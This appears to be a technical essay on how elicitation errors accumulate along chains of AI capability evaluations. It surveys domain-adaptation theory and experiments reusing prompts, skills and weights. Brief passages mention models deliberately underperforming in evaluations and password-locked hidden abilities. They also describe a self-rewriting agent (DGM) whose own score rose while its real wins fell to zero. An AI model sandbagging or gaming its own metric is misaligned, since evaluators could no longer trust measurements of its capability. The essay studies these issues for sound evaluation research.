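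Later experiments confirm the effect. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) first trained a classifier on only 1,000 images. This early training lowered the classifier's final accuracy, even after 160 further passes through the full dataset, and longer training on the small set lowered it more. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) offers an explanation. Engineers choose random initial weights that are easy to overwrite, but a warm-started network has to overwrite features it has already learned, which may be much harder.

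The damage is often repairable. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) trained networks on half of a dataset for 100 passes, then on all of it for another 100. Shrinking the weights and adding noise between the two stages, or resetting only the last layer, sometimes made a large network more accurate than a cold start did. Rescaling the weights raised accuracy even more. An evaluator could therefore keep part of what the model learned from an earlier task without keeping all of its weights. These results all come from image classifiers, and they don't apply when evaluators change only the prompt or scaffold, because the weights then stay the same.

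For language models, the closest evidence concerns loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn new material. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained eight models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting token embeddings. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle, they trained a copy of each model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how quickly its errors fell, and discarded the copy.

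At first, the earlier languages helped most models learn Vietnamese. The 314-million-parameter model improved by more than 1.5% on the study's measure. Later the trend reversed in every model. The two smallest began to get worse right after the first cycle, and the 83-million-parameter model began to get worse after the seventh. By then it had trained on 56 batches of text, so anyone who stopped after 20 would have concluded that warm starts only help.

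Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues estimate that the number of tokens before the onset is proportional to the number of parameters to the power 0.83, so doubling a model's size would delay the onset by a factor of about 1.8. They predict an onset after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters. The effect is small, and it also appeared in three models trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt changes of task are not its only cause.

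This is weak evidence against chains of evaluations. Ten rounds of fine-tuning on, say, ten million tokens each would add only 100 million tokens, far below the trillions at which the predicted effect sets in. If a developer has already trained a model past that point, the effect will harm both warm and cold starts, since both begin with that model's weights. Repeated fine-tuning is more likely to cause trouble by teaching the model habits that suit only the earlier tasks.

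Negative transfer occurs when a warm start from a related task does worse than a cold start would have done. The harm can be severe. *Neural Dual Bounds* (2026) uses a neural network to predict starting values for an optimisation algorithm. On one of the nine problems in a comparison, the algorithm was roughly six orders of magnitude worse off after ten iterations than if it had started from zero.

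### Targets that evaluators cannot run

Some of the tasks that matter most, such as an attack on a working power grid, are too dangerous to run, and others would take months. For these tasks, evaluators must reuse the settings from the most similar task they can run. Because they do no elicitation on the target task, the contraction factor for this link is 1, and the error can grow by the full drift.

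In the earlier chain, drift is 0.1 per task and the error levels off at 0.14. Adding one link without elicitation raises the bound to 0.24, and adding three raises it to 0.44. At 50 points per unit of distance, the possible shortfall rises from 7 points to 12 with one such link and to 22 with three.

More work on the last runnable task can reduce the 0.14, but not the drift that follows. Evaluators must also guess the size of that drift, because measuring it would require knowing the best settings for the target. They can be wrong if they assume it resembles the earlier drifts. In the two-strategy example, they would have measured zero drift on every task up to s = 0.4 and wrongly concluded that A was still best at s = 1.

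Elicitation on a safe substitute provides feedback only on substitute performance, so it moves the settings towards the best ones for the substitute. Those may be further from the best settings for the target than the starting settings were. For example, a model may do best on a one-day version of a month-long project by keeping all its work in its context window. A month of work would not fit, so the model would need to keep notes instead.

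### Starting from several places

Evaluators can test for contraction on any task they can run, preferably one late in the chain. They run elicitation with the same budget from several starting points that are far apart. These should include the warm start and a cold start from a generic prompt and the original weights, and could also include a different strategy or settings from an unrelated task. They score each result on fresh items. If elicitation contracts the error from all these starts, the final scores should agree to within random variation. If the scores clearly disagree, some of the starting error has survived, and each lower score understates the model's capability by at least its gap from the highest score.

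No one appears to have published such a test for a chain of capability evaluations. Qu and colleagues ran a similar test on their controller, starting the coefficient at five values between 0.01 and 0.8. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended answers, ranged from 22.7% for the lowest starting value to 15.2% for the highest. The controller eventually brought the learning signal to a similar level in all five runs, so anyone who checked only the signal would have concluded that the starting point no longer mattered. Qu and colleagues suspected that the runs with higher starting values had learned too little early on. When they raised the target signal later in training to compensate, the gap among the four higher starting values narrowed from 4.4 points to 1.8.

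Agreement between nearby starts proves little. In the example with two strategies, ten wordings of the prompt for A would all score 0.3 at s = 0.7, which is 0.4 below the best score. Even distant starts can miss a better strategy. If one in ten distant starts leads to it, ten starts will all miss it 35% of the time, and evaluators would need 29 starts for a 95% chance of finding it. The elicitation method may also limit all the starts in the same way, or the model may be deliberately underperforming from each one.

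The comparison also needs enough runs and enough time. When success rates are near 50%, evaluators need about 770 runs per start to measure the difference between two scores to within five percentage points at 95% confidence. A short trial may favour the wrong start. *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* (2026) compared ways of enlarging a trained language model before training it further. Exact copies of existing parts were the best start for short training, but a different start was sometimes better when training lasted longer.

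Evaluators who can't establish contraction can still limit the shortfall by running both a warm and a cold start and keeping the better result. If the cold start falls 15 points short of the best score, the better of the two falls at most 15 points short, regardless of the chain's length or earlier errors. At s = 0.7, a cold start that tried both strategies would find B and eliminate the shortfall. The warm start is still useful because it may succeed where the cold start gets no signal, as it did on the ten-branch task.

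Choosing between the two results is a form of tuning, so evaluators should score the chosen result on new items. If both have a true success rate of 50% and evaluators estimate each from 100 runs, the higher estimate will be about 2.8 percentage points too high on average. Evaluators can also pick the worse result because the scores are noisy, but this is likely only when the two are close.

Running both starts on every task takes more steps than running cold starts alone, so evaluators may want to run cold starts on only a few tasks. In the earlier example of ten tasks, adding cold starts on the fifth and tenth would raise the total from 150 steps to 252, about half of the 510 needed for ten cold starts. The sixth task would then start from the better of the two results on the fifth, which could remove an error inherited from the first four.

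## Classifiers adapted through a series of shifting datasets

Gradual domain adaptation is a well-studied case in machine learning of errors accumulating along a chain. Engineers train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, on correctly labelled data, then need to use it on data that look different. For example, a classifier trained on school photographs from the 1920s may do poorly on photographs from the 1970s. If the engineers have unlabelled photographs from the years between, they can have the classifier label those from the next few years, retrain it on those labels, and repeat until they reach the 1970s. Nobody corrects the labels along the way, so each retrained classifier is trained on the previous one's mistakes.

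### A bound that grows exponentially

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved the first useful error bound for this procedure, which they call gradual self-training. Their proof covers linear classifiers, which separate two classes of points with a straight boundary. It assumes that each dataset has such a boundary, with nearly all the points on the correct side and at least a distance m, called the margin, away from it. The best boundary may change between datasets, but each point must move less than m in one step, and the two classes must keep the same proportions. The points must also not lie too far from the origin on average. A misclassified point has a loss of 1, a correctly classified point beyond the margin has a loss of 0, and a correctly classified point inside the margin has a loss in between.

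Suppose the classifier has an average loss of L, and then each point moves by at most d. The classifier can now mislabel only points that it already had wrong or that lay within d of the boundary. Each of these had a loss of at least 1 − d/m, so they make up at most L/(1 − d/m) of the data. This share enters the bound twice. The wrong labels can mislead the retraining by that much, and the new classifier's loss on those labels can differ from its true loss by that much again. The result is

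new loss ≤ 2L/(1 − d/m) + fresh error,

where the fresh error consists of the loss of the best linear classifier and a sampling error that shrinks with the square root of the number of examples.

This has the same form as the recursion for elicitation, but a factor of at least 2 replaces the contraction factor, so the bound grows exponentially. If points move by half the margin at each step, the factor is 4. For a classifier that starts with a loss of 0.1%, the bound then exceeds 100% after five steps, even with unlimited data.

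The bound is still useful for a classifier that starts with no loss, because the loss stays at zero if the classes remain separable and unlabelled data are unlimited. Adapting directly to the last dataset has no such guarantee. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, the positive points move from (1, 1) to (1, 1/3) and then to (1, −1/3), while the negative points mirror them, starting at (−1, −1). The original classifier uses only the second coordinate, so it gets every point in the last dataset wrong, and retraining on its labels there cannot help. But it gets every point in the middle dataset right, and retraining there with a margin of 1 makes it rely mainly on the first coordinate, which still separates the classes in the last dataset.

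Kumar and colleagues also show that the error can grow exponentially. In another example, a few positive points start on the wrong side of the boundary, and further groups of positive points cross it over time. The classifier labels each group as negative once it has crossed, so retraining doesn't move the boundary, although a different boundary would classify every point correctly throughout. The error starts at 1%, rises to 1.5%, 2.5%, 4.5% and 8.5% after every second step, and eventually reaches 50%. It grows this fast only because each group is twice as large as the one before. With groups of equal size, it would rise linearly. The example rules out a slower-growing bound under the same assumptions, but it isn't evidence that exponential growth is typical.

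Under other conditions, errors accumulate slowly or not at all. If the data never change, the loss after T rounds is at most T + 1 times the initial loss. If each class is a round, normally distributed cloud of points that moves slowly, and the first classifier is close enough to the best one, the procedure recovers the best classifier at every step. This result requires unlimited data, and Kumar and colleagues assume but do not prove that each retraining finds the exact best solution near its starting point.

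### Errors that add up instead of multiplying

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, obtained a bound without exponential growth. Kumar and colleagues had counted the points that a shift might cause the classifier to mislabel. Wang and colleagues instead bound the change in average loss. They assume that a small change in an input can change the classifier's output only slightly, and that a small change in output can change the loss only slightly. When the data move, the average loss then changes at most in proportion to the distance. Retraining on the classifier's own labels produces a new classifier that nearly agrees with the old one, apart from sampling error. Each step therefore adds something to the loss but does not multiply the loss already there. For T steps with n examples each, the bound is

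final loss ≤ ε₀ + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT)),

where O hides constants and Õ also hides logarithms. The initial loss is ε₀, and Δ is the average distance between neighbouring datasets, measured roughly by how far points must travel to turn one dataset into the next. TΔ is therefore the length of the whole path. T/√n is the sampling error from T rounds of retraining, and 1/√(nT) is a sampling error that shrinks as the classifier sees more data in total.

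The path length appears because every movement of the data can add to the loss, whether or not it leads towards the final dataset. He, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Gradual Domain Adaptation* that the path is never shorter than the direct distance between the first and last datasets. The two are equal only if the intermediate datasets lie in order along a shortest path. A series that rotated images by 90 degrees and then back to 60 would cover 120 degrees, about twice as far as necessary.

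However, this bound doesn't explain why retraining helps. By the same argument about moving data, the original classifier's final loss without retraining is at most ε₀ plus a constant times the direct distance, with no sampling errors from retraining. The additive bound can also be higher than the earlier one. For separable classes, unlimited data and no initial loss, the bound from Kumar and colleagues stays at zero, while the one from Wang and colleagues grows with the path.

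### Accuracy with and without intermediate datasets

The experiments give a better reason to use intermediate datasets. Kumar and colleagues trained a small neural network to sort American high-school portraits by gender, using 2,000 photographs from 1905 to 1935. It was 75% accurate on photographs from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later photographs raised its accuracy to 77%. Self-training in stages on the 14,000 photographs in between raised it to 84% instead.

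The difference was larger for handwritten digits that the researchers rotated by up to 60 degrees. Accuracy on the most rotated digits was 32% without adaptation, 33% with direct adaptation and 88% with gradual adaptation. When the network trained on all the unlabelled images at once, it reached 38%, so the order of the images mattered as well as their number.

Gradual self-training also depended on regularisation, here dropout and batch normalisation. In a separate comparison on rotated digits, accuracy was 84% with regularisation and 46% without it. Using ten times as many images barely narrowed the gap. Kumar and colleagues explain that a classifier already fits the labels it generates, so without regularisation, training on them need not change it.

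He et al. varied the number of intermediate datasets. They used digits rotated by 45 degrees, digits with shifted pixel values, the portraits, and tabular forest data for predicting the type of tree cover. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the final dataset.

| Intermediate datasets | Rotated digits | Shifted pixels | Portraits | Forest data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (direct adaptation) | 50.3 | 40.5 | 73.3 | 63.0 |
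| 1 | 56.3 | 54.2 | 74.5 | 65.9 |
| 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 77.0 | 66.9 |
| 3 | 66.3 | 73.9 | 80.7 | 66.9 |
| 4 | 75.5 | 77.4 | 82.0 | 67.7 |

He and colleagues then generated artificial datasets to fill the gaps between the real ones. With four real intermediate datasets of rotated digits, adding one, two, three or four artificial datasets to each gap gave accuracies of 83.8%, 84.0%, 86.4% and 82.7%. With no real intermediate datasets, the artificial ones lowered accuracy from 50.3% to between 47% and 49%, perhaps because they didn't follow the actual rotation.

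Kumar and colleagues tested another unsuitable series of datasets. Over twenty steps, they replaced more and more upright digits with digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. The mixture changed only slightly at each step, but every new digit was fully rotated. Accuracy was 33.5%, almost the same as with direct adaptation.

### Step size against number of steps

Wang and colleagues found that the final error on all four of their datasets first fell and then rose as they added steps. Their bound explains the rise, because every retraining adds sampling error, but it hardly explains the fall. If all the datasets lie on a shortest path, inserting more of them leaves TΔ unchanged and reduces only 1/√(nT). Ignoring constants, this term is already just 0.003 with ten steps and 10,000 examples per step, compared with 0.1 for T/√n. Unless the hidden constants and logarithms are large, their formula for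 the best number of steps amounts to taking the longest steps allowed. The exact number remains unclear, as He and colleagues concede, and they suggest choosing it by trial on examples that the classifier labels with high confidence.

In *Pave Your Own Path*, Zeng, Qiu and colleagues (2025) derive a clearer trade-off for graphs, which are networks of linked items such as papers that cite each other. They assume that the loss from a shift grows as a power of its distance, with an exponent greater than 1, and in practice they use 2. A direct shift over a distance D then causes a loss of CD², where C is a constant. Dividing the shift into T equal steps reduces the loss to T × C(D/T)², or CD²/T. If each retraining adds an error of a, the total is aT + CD²/T, which is smallest when T = D√(C/a).

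With D = 1, C = 1 and a = 0.01, the best number of steps is ten, which adds 0.20 to the bound. Five or twenty steps would each add 0.25, and a single step would add 1.01. Intermediate steps help because one large shift adds more to the bound than several small ones that cover the same distance. If a shift's contribution were proportional to its distance, dividing it would only add training error.

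The assumption that Zeng and colleagues call mild is very strong. It covers any fixed classifier and any pair of graphs, so if the path from the first graph to the last were divided into ever smaller steps without retraining, the total change in loss would shrink towards zero. A fixed classifier would then have the same loss at both ends and wouldn't need to be adapted. The formula illustrates the trade-off, but engineers shouldn't use it to calculate the number of steps.

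Gradual adaptation was nevertheless more accurate than direct adaptation in their experiments, by an average of 6.8% on airport networks, 3.6% on social networks and 3.4% on citation networks. Direct adaptation did better in a few cases. It also did better when the graphs had not shifted, because the extra rounds of self-training then only introduced wrong labels.

Other recent work tries to reduce the error that each step adds. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation*, train on two neighbouring datasets at once and gradually shift the weight from the older to the newer. They report gains of 0.9 to 11.2 percentage points over the next-best method. *ADAPT* (2025), which applies the theory to malware detection, explains that discarding doubtful labels makes the remaining labels more accurate but leaves fewer of them, which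 increases the sampling error.

*Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns a continuous path between datasets and repeatedly checks it against the true labels of the first one. The paper reports 97.0% on rotated digits, compared with 83.8% for gradual self-training and 86.4% for the method from He and colleagues. The two older figures match results from the original papers, which used rotations of 60 and 45 degrees, so the three results may not be directly comparable. The theory has changed less than the methods. The bound in *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) still adds up terms along the path, including one for changes in the correct labels.

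### Applying the results to capability evaluations

The most important difference is that evaluators can often score the new task, whereas self-training has no true labels after the first dataset. *Continual Segmentation under Joint Nonstationarity* (2026) models the effect of adding true labels. If a share γ of the learning comes from the model's own labels and the rest from true ones, and the latest model always supplies the labels, then

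new error = (1 − γ)ε₀ + γ × old error,

where ε₀ is the error from learning with true labels alone. With γ = 0.5 and ε₀ = 4%, an error of 20% falls to 12%, 8% and 6% in three rounds. The equation is an assumption about how models learn, but it shows how even partial feedback can turn a growing error into a shrinking one.

Evaluators lose this advantage if they can't score the new task reliably. Suppose they use a language model to grade long reports and adjust it for each new type using its own earlier grades. If the grader wrongly rejects an unusual but correct solution, its later versions may learn to do the same, and the evaluators will record failures that never happened. People could supply some true labels by grading a sample of each new type of report.

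The experiment with the changing mixture of digits is also relevant to evaluators who design a chain. They might start with a set of one-hour tasks and replace a tenth of them with one-day tasks at each link. The average score could then change smoothly even though no task takes between an hour and a day. Using tasks of two, four and eight hours would be better, provided that the best settings change gradually with task length.

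The numerical bounds do not carry over to capability evaluations, because they concern a classifier's loss, and nobody has an agreed way to measure the distance between two agent tasks or the margin of a prompt. Even for classifiers, a growing upper bound does not prove that the actual error grows. In one of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a network adapted to the same 2,000 digits through twenty rotations of 3 degrees each and was still 93% accurate. The smallest factor in their theorem, 2, would allow an error to grow about a millionfold over twenty steps. The theorem does not cover neural networks, but the result shows how far a worst-case calculation can be from what happens. Evaluators who calculate a large possible shortfall for a long chain therefore still have to measure whether it occurs.

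## Reusing prompts, skills and fine-tuned weights in language models

In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers gave language models material from related tasks and measured the effect. Most wanted to know how well models learn from experience, so their comparisons don't always separate the effect of a related task from that of extra attempts or extra training.

### Gains for some models, losses for others

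The simplest way to reuse earlier attempts is to include a record of them in the prompt. *EvaLearn* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) arranged 648 difficult problems into 182 sequences of seven, each covering one type of task, such as summarisation or logical reasoning. For each new problem, the prompt contained the earlier problems in the sequence, the model's answers and a grader's feedback on them, so each sequence is a chain of six links. In the cold-start comparison, the same models attempted each problem separately. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

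| Model | Cold start | In sequence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 54.3 | 64.8 | +10.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.4 | 35.6 | +7.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking mode | 31.2 | 37.4 | +6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23.8 | 25.5 | +1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 32.6 | 32.7 | +0.1 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 31.3 | 31.2 | −0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43.5 | 41.5 | −2.0 |
| Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro | 57.1 | 51.6 | −5.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.7 | 46.4 | −9.3 |

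From cold starts, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored about a point apart, but in sequence the gap was 18 points. Testing only in sequence would have understated DeepSeek-R1 by about nine points, and testing only from cold starts would have understated o3-mini by about ten. The averages also understate the effect of earlier problems, because the first problem in each sequence has none before it. If DeepSeek-R1 solved those first problems at its cold-start rate, it lost nearly 11 points on the other six. All nine models are now old, and newer ones may respond differently.

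The effect also varied by task type. GPT-4o's overall score hardly changed, but it gained 18 points in mathematics and lost about three each in summarisation and logical reasoning. Seven of the nine models got worse at summarisation. Dou and colleagues suggest that summarising relies more on what a model learned in pre-training, and that more experience can interfere with it. But most task types had only 60 problems, so a cold-start score near 50% on one type is uncertain by about 13 points either way.

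Most models did better when the record contained feedback on their own answers than when it contained the correct answers to the earlier problems. In logical reasoning, o3-mini solved at least one problem in every sequence when it received feedback, but sometimes solved none when it received only the correct answers.

### Stored skills, retries and replays

Agents can also save instructions and programs for later tasks. Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues (2026), in *Phronix*, describe software that does this automatically while an agent works. They gave three OpenAI models the same 30 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in open-source programs. Without the software, GPT-5.4 solved 29% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 27% and GPT-5.6 Sol 65%. In a first run with the software, which started with no saved skills and added them from task to task, the models solved 67%, 74% and 88%. In a second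 run, which started with the skills saved in the first, they solved 91%, 87% and 89%.

Devarajan and colleagues call the first run a cold start, but only its first task is a cold start in the sense used here. By the last task, the agent could draw on 29 earlier ones, so the run is a chain of up to 29 links. In the second run, which repeats the same 30 tasks, the models solved 93–95% of the previously solved tasks on the first attempt. They used about 0.4 million tokens per task, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 million for a single attempt without the store. An agent can evidently repeat a solution with fewer tokens, but this is weak evidence about transfer to a different task.

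The first run is more relevant to chains, but the comparison is uneven because the models had one measured attempt per task without the store and up to five with it. If attempts were independent, GPT-5.4's success rate would rise from 29% to at most 64% with three attempts and at most 82% with five. Retries alone might therefore explain its 67% success rate with the store. But GPT-5.4 used slightly fewer tokens per task over all its attempts in the first run than in one attempt without the store, so the saved skills may have shortened its work. The agent could also learn from its own failed attempts at the same task. To isolate what came from other tasks, researchers would have to allow the same retries but empty the store before each task.

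Two of the 30 tasks concern astropy, a Python library for astronomy. In the second run, no model solved either task on the first attempt, and over repeated runs the models solved them only 9 times out of 22. Devarajan and colleagues blame a fault in the benchmark's environment. The agent spent its first attempt discovering that the environment was broken, not its repair, even though it had already worked on the same tasks in the first run. Evaluators who allowed only one attempt would have recorded two failures that had little to do with the model's ability.

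A store may also work well only for the models that filled it. Devarajan and colleagues report, though they did not measure the loss, that skills transfer less well between model families because a skill partly reflects how the original model responds to instructions.

### Choosing a related task

Results from *SkillFocus* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) suggest that evaluators choosing a related task are better guided by a shared procedure than by a shared subject. The researchers improved a set of written instructions for DeepSeek-V4-Flash over several rounds, using changes proposed by GPT-5.4. Before the first round, they sorted the tasks by the procedures required, such as checking which cells of a spreadsheet are filled before writing to it. When they sorted the tasks by overall similarity instead, final accuracy was 8.2 to 18.8 points lower on the three benchmarks they compared.

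The researchers also tested whether evidence about the procedure under revision works better than evidence about another procedure. They generated new revisions from 15 saved points in earlier runs, changing only the evidence, so each comparison covers one link. When they revised the procedure with the most unsolved tasks, matching evidence raised scores by 9.4 points on the tasks that supplied the evidence, compared with 5.0 points for evidence from other tasks. On tasks that had supplied no evidence, the gains were 4.1 and 3.6 points.

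The matching evidence had a clear advantage only where the revision could fit the tasks it was based on. On other tasks, the advantage was half a point, too small to mean much with 15 cases. This is mildly encouraging for warm starts, since evidence about a different procedure was still useful. But both kinds of evidence came from the same benchmark, so the experiment does not cover more distant tasks.

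Training on one subject can improve performance on a very different one. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, schedules and web research, but no software engineering. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro, another set of software repairs, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. It ran formal tests in 73% of its attempts, up from 38%, and reread less. Checking work and keeping track of what has been read are useful in both office work and programming.

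This experiment tested a single link with a single training run. Ritchie and colleagues did not train another copy on an equal amount of software work, so we can't tell whether the office tasks were a good choice or only better than no extra training. They count 77 software tasks that only the trained model solved, but the average score rose by only about 42 tasks out of 731, so the trained model must have failed about 35 tasks that the original solved. This figure is approximate because the equivalent count for office tasks is slightly higher than the reported score allows, and some of the changes in both directions are due to chance. Still, evaluators who kept only the fine-tuned weights might have missed some of what the original model could do.

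### Where reused experience stops helping

A model can score higher after reuse without having become better at the task. Ban, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Artifact-to-Capability* using Gomoku, a board game won by the first player to place five stones in a row. They used three existing methods of learning from experience, all with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each link in this experiment connects one game or version of a program to the next, so the task hardly changes.

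With Reflexion, the model wrote notes about its games and read them before each move. Each set contained seven notes, so the chain had about seven links. Over 1,756 board positions, the notes raised the share of good moves from 8.0% to between 9.2% and 10.3%, depending on the set, because the model made fewer illegal moves. The share of legal moves rose from 50% to between 64% and 84%, but the share of good moves among them fell from 16.0% to between 11.6% and 14.5%. In METR's terms, the notes fixed a spurious failure but not the real one. Newly legal moves might have come in harder positions, so Ban and colleagues also checked two of the sets using only positions where the model moved legally both with and without notes. In both sets, the model still lost more good moves than it gained when it used the notes.

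With Voyager, the model saved its experience as small programs and wrote a script to choose between them. In each of 20 games against the strongest opponent, it reached a position where it could win in one move, blocked the opponent instead, and lost. The saved programs included a correct check for winning moves, but the script checked for threats first and never reached it. The 20 games followed only four different sequences of moves, so they provide fewer than 20 independent cases. Evaluators who build a scaffold from components that worked on earlier tasks could have the same problem.

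The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which rewrites its own strategy program, produced a chain of six links. Ban and colleagues tested several versions on the same positions and against the same opponent.

| Version | Links from the original | Good moves in test positions | Wins in 20 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 48.7% | 20 |
| OB-3 | 3 | 70.5% | 19 |
| OB-5 | 4 | 64.6% | 9 |
| OB-6 | 5 | 63.0% | 0 |
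| OB-7 | 6 | 63.0% | 0 |

The original program won every game against this opponent, so evaluators who started afresh would have done better than those who used any later version in the table. The last version won no games, although it still chose good moves more often than the original in the test positions. DGM judged its revisions by its own score, which more than doubled between the first revision and the last, so the chain had plenty of feedback, but it did not track success in these games.

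This is the only one of these experiments that measures each version in a chain on a fixed test. The harm grew over the last versions, but the experiment covers only one chain, one model and one game. Ban and colleagues also cite work by Shang and colleagues in which an agent's success rate first rose and then fell as its collection of skills grew.

Evaluators can try to prevent such a decline by checking each revision before they adopt it. Wang and colleagues accepted new instructions only if they raised the average score on two sets of tasks, one of which had not been used to make the revision. This check keeps a revision from lowering the measured average, but the revision can still raise scores on some tasks while lowering them on others. The check would not help if the score were misleading, as it was for DGM.

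### Eliciting an ability or teaching one

Training on a related task can create a new ability or reveal one the model already had. Ritchie and colleagues hypothesize that their office tasks revealed an existing ability, because the tasks contained no knowledge of the software the model later repaired. But before the main training, their model had also imitated 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, and it may have learned new working habits from them.

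Changing only the prompt can also teach a model. The instructions that Wang and colleagues developed with GPT-5.4 raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on spreadsheet tasks from 21.8% to 77.1% without changing its weights. Some of the instructions may describe methods that the model would not have found by itself.

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) defines a system's capability by what it can achieve within a limit on work and a limit on the information in the task. It defines assistance as a change to the task input that lets the same system reach a target with less work, or do better with the same amount, such as a hint that identifies the faulty function in a program. Reuse means that a run depends on something the system kept from earlier work, so that replacing the kept item would change the run.

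The saved skills in the experiment by Devarajan and colleagues count as assistance if the system is the model alone, because they reach it through the prompt, and as reuse if the system includes the store of skills. In either case, the definitions don't settle whether the ability is new. Reuse may not even help, because a stored skill can change the steps a model takes without improving the result. The definitions are useful to evaluators because they require a stated budget and a comparison in which only one thing changes.

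Whether training added a new capability or only made success more frequent can depend on how many attempts the budget allows. In one of Sunehag's examples, a model succeeds in 10% of attempts in one state and 40% in another. To have a 90% chance of at least one success, it needs 22 attempts in the first state and 5 in the second. Suppose these are the states before and after training, and a reliable test can identify a success. If the budget allows 22 attempts, the original model could already solve the task, and training only made success more frequent. If the budget allows 5, the original model has a 41% chance of solving it, so much of the trained model's capability at that budget is new.

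Evaluators can therefore start by giving the original model more attempts at the target task. If it succeeds, it already had the ability, but repeated failure doesn't rule this out, since success may just be rare. Evaluators can also describe the new behaviour in a prompt. If an instruction to run tests raised the original Qwen model's score on SWE-Bench Pro by as much as the office training did, the training would have mostly elicited an ability the model already had. To measure how much of the gain comes from training in general, such as learning the format of tool calls, evaluators can train a third copy for just as long on tasks that don't share the relevant procedure. For stored notes or skills, the matching control is to replace them with equally long ones from an unrelated task.

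A more decisive control would use models whose abilities the researchers already know. They could train two models on the same related task, one with an ability locked behind a password, as in *The Elicitation Game*, and one whose training data never covered the subject. Any improvement in the second model would have to come mostly from teaching, while the locked model could also improve through elicitation. If both improved equally, evaluators could not take a similar gain in an ordinary model as a sign of hidden ability.

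### An experiment on chain length

The office training and the comparison of evidence for revisions each contain only one link, so they cannot show whether errors accumulate. *EvaLearn* and the first run by Devarajan and colleagues use longer sequences, but the problem changes at every position. If models did worse on the seventh problem than on the second, the seventh might just be harder. To measure accumulation, researchers would have to keep the last task the same and vary the number of tasks before it.

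Suppose evaluators arrange nine tasks from short to long and use the ninth as the target. They build chains of one, two, four and eight links by starting at the eighth, seventh, fifth and first tasks. Each task in a chain gets one round of elicitation with a fixed budget, and the final scores come from items not used for tuning. All four chains reach the target from the eighth task, so the drift in the last link is the same for all of them. Any difference between their final scores must therefore come from the earlier links or from chance.

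The cold start should spend nine rounds on the target alone, with a score after rounds one, two, three, five and nine. The score after one round shows what the same effort on the target achieves without anything from related tasks. The later scores match the total number of rounds in each chain, so they show whether the evaluators would have done better to spend all their effort on the target. The four chains and the cold start take 28 rounds in total, which would be 56 engineer-weeks at two per round, the low end of what METR spent on tuning a scaffold for one model. Researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with different tasks, because an error made along a chain affects all the runs at its end. An automatic method of revising prompts would greatly reduce the engineering time.

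To measure contraction, researchers could run each chain twice, once with a good prompt on the first task and once with a deliberately poor one. Suppose the poor prompt lowers the first-task score by 20 points. If each link halves the gap, 5 points remain after two links and about 1 after four. If each link preserves 90% of the gap, 16 points remain after two links, 13 after four and 9 after eight. The final gaps are comparable because every chain ends at the same target. Small gaps take hundreds of runs to measure, so researchers could detect slow contraction but would struggle to measure the small gaps left by fast contraction.

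Fine-tuning needs another control, because a longer chain also trains the model for longer. Researchers could train a copy for the same number of steps on a random mixture of the chain's tasks. If the copy performed equally well on the target, the amount of training, rather than the order of the tasks, would explain the result, including any loss of plasticity.

A smaller first version could use the sequences that Dou and colleagues have already built. The seventh problem would be the target, and the model would start zero, one, two, four or six problems before it. For all 182 sequences, this takes about 3,300 answers per model. The cold start with the same total number of tokens could use the extra tokens for several attempts at the seventh problem, from which the model chooses one answer. With 182 targets for each length, the experiment would reliably detect only differences of ten points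 or more, about as large as the overall changes for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

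## Estimating a score from scores on related tasks

If evaluators can't run a task, or can't afford to, they can estimate a model's score on it. They can predict the score from the model's results on similar tasks, or put several tests on a common scale using models that were run on more than one of them. Poor elicitation settings affect the estimate only if they distorted the scores it uses, but the estimate also has other errors, which accumulate differently along a chain.

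### Predicting from similar tasks

*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) bases its predictions on the similarity of task descriptions. Its method, Active Learning for Capability Evaluation (ACE), first uses a language model to divide a subject such as mathematics into areas, and each area into narrow capabilities such as graph colouring. The language model writes problems for each capability, solves them and checks the solutions. A text encoder then turns each capability's description into a list of 512 numbers. Another program reduces each list to two numbers, which place the capability on a map where similar capabilities are close together.

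Evaluators test the model on two capabilities picked at random and fit a smooth surface to the scores. The surface gives a predicted score for every other point on the map and a measure of its uncertainty. The evaluators then pick another capability, test the model on it, refit the surface, and repeat until they decide to stop. They can pick the capability with the most uncertain prediction, or the one whose score would most reduce uncertainty over the whole map.

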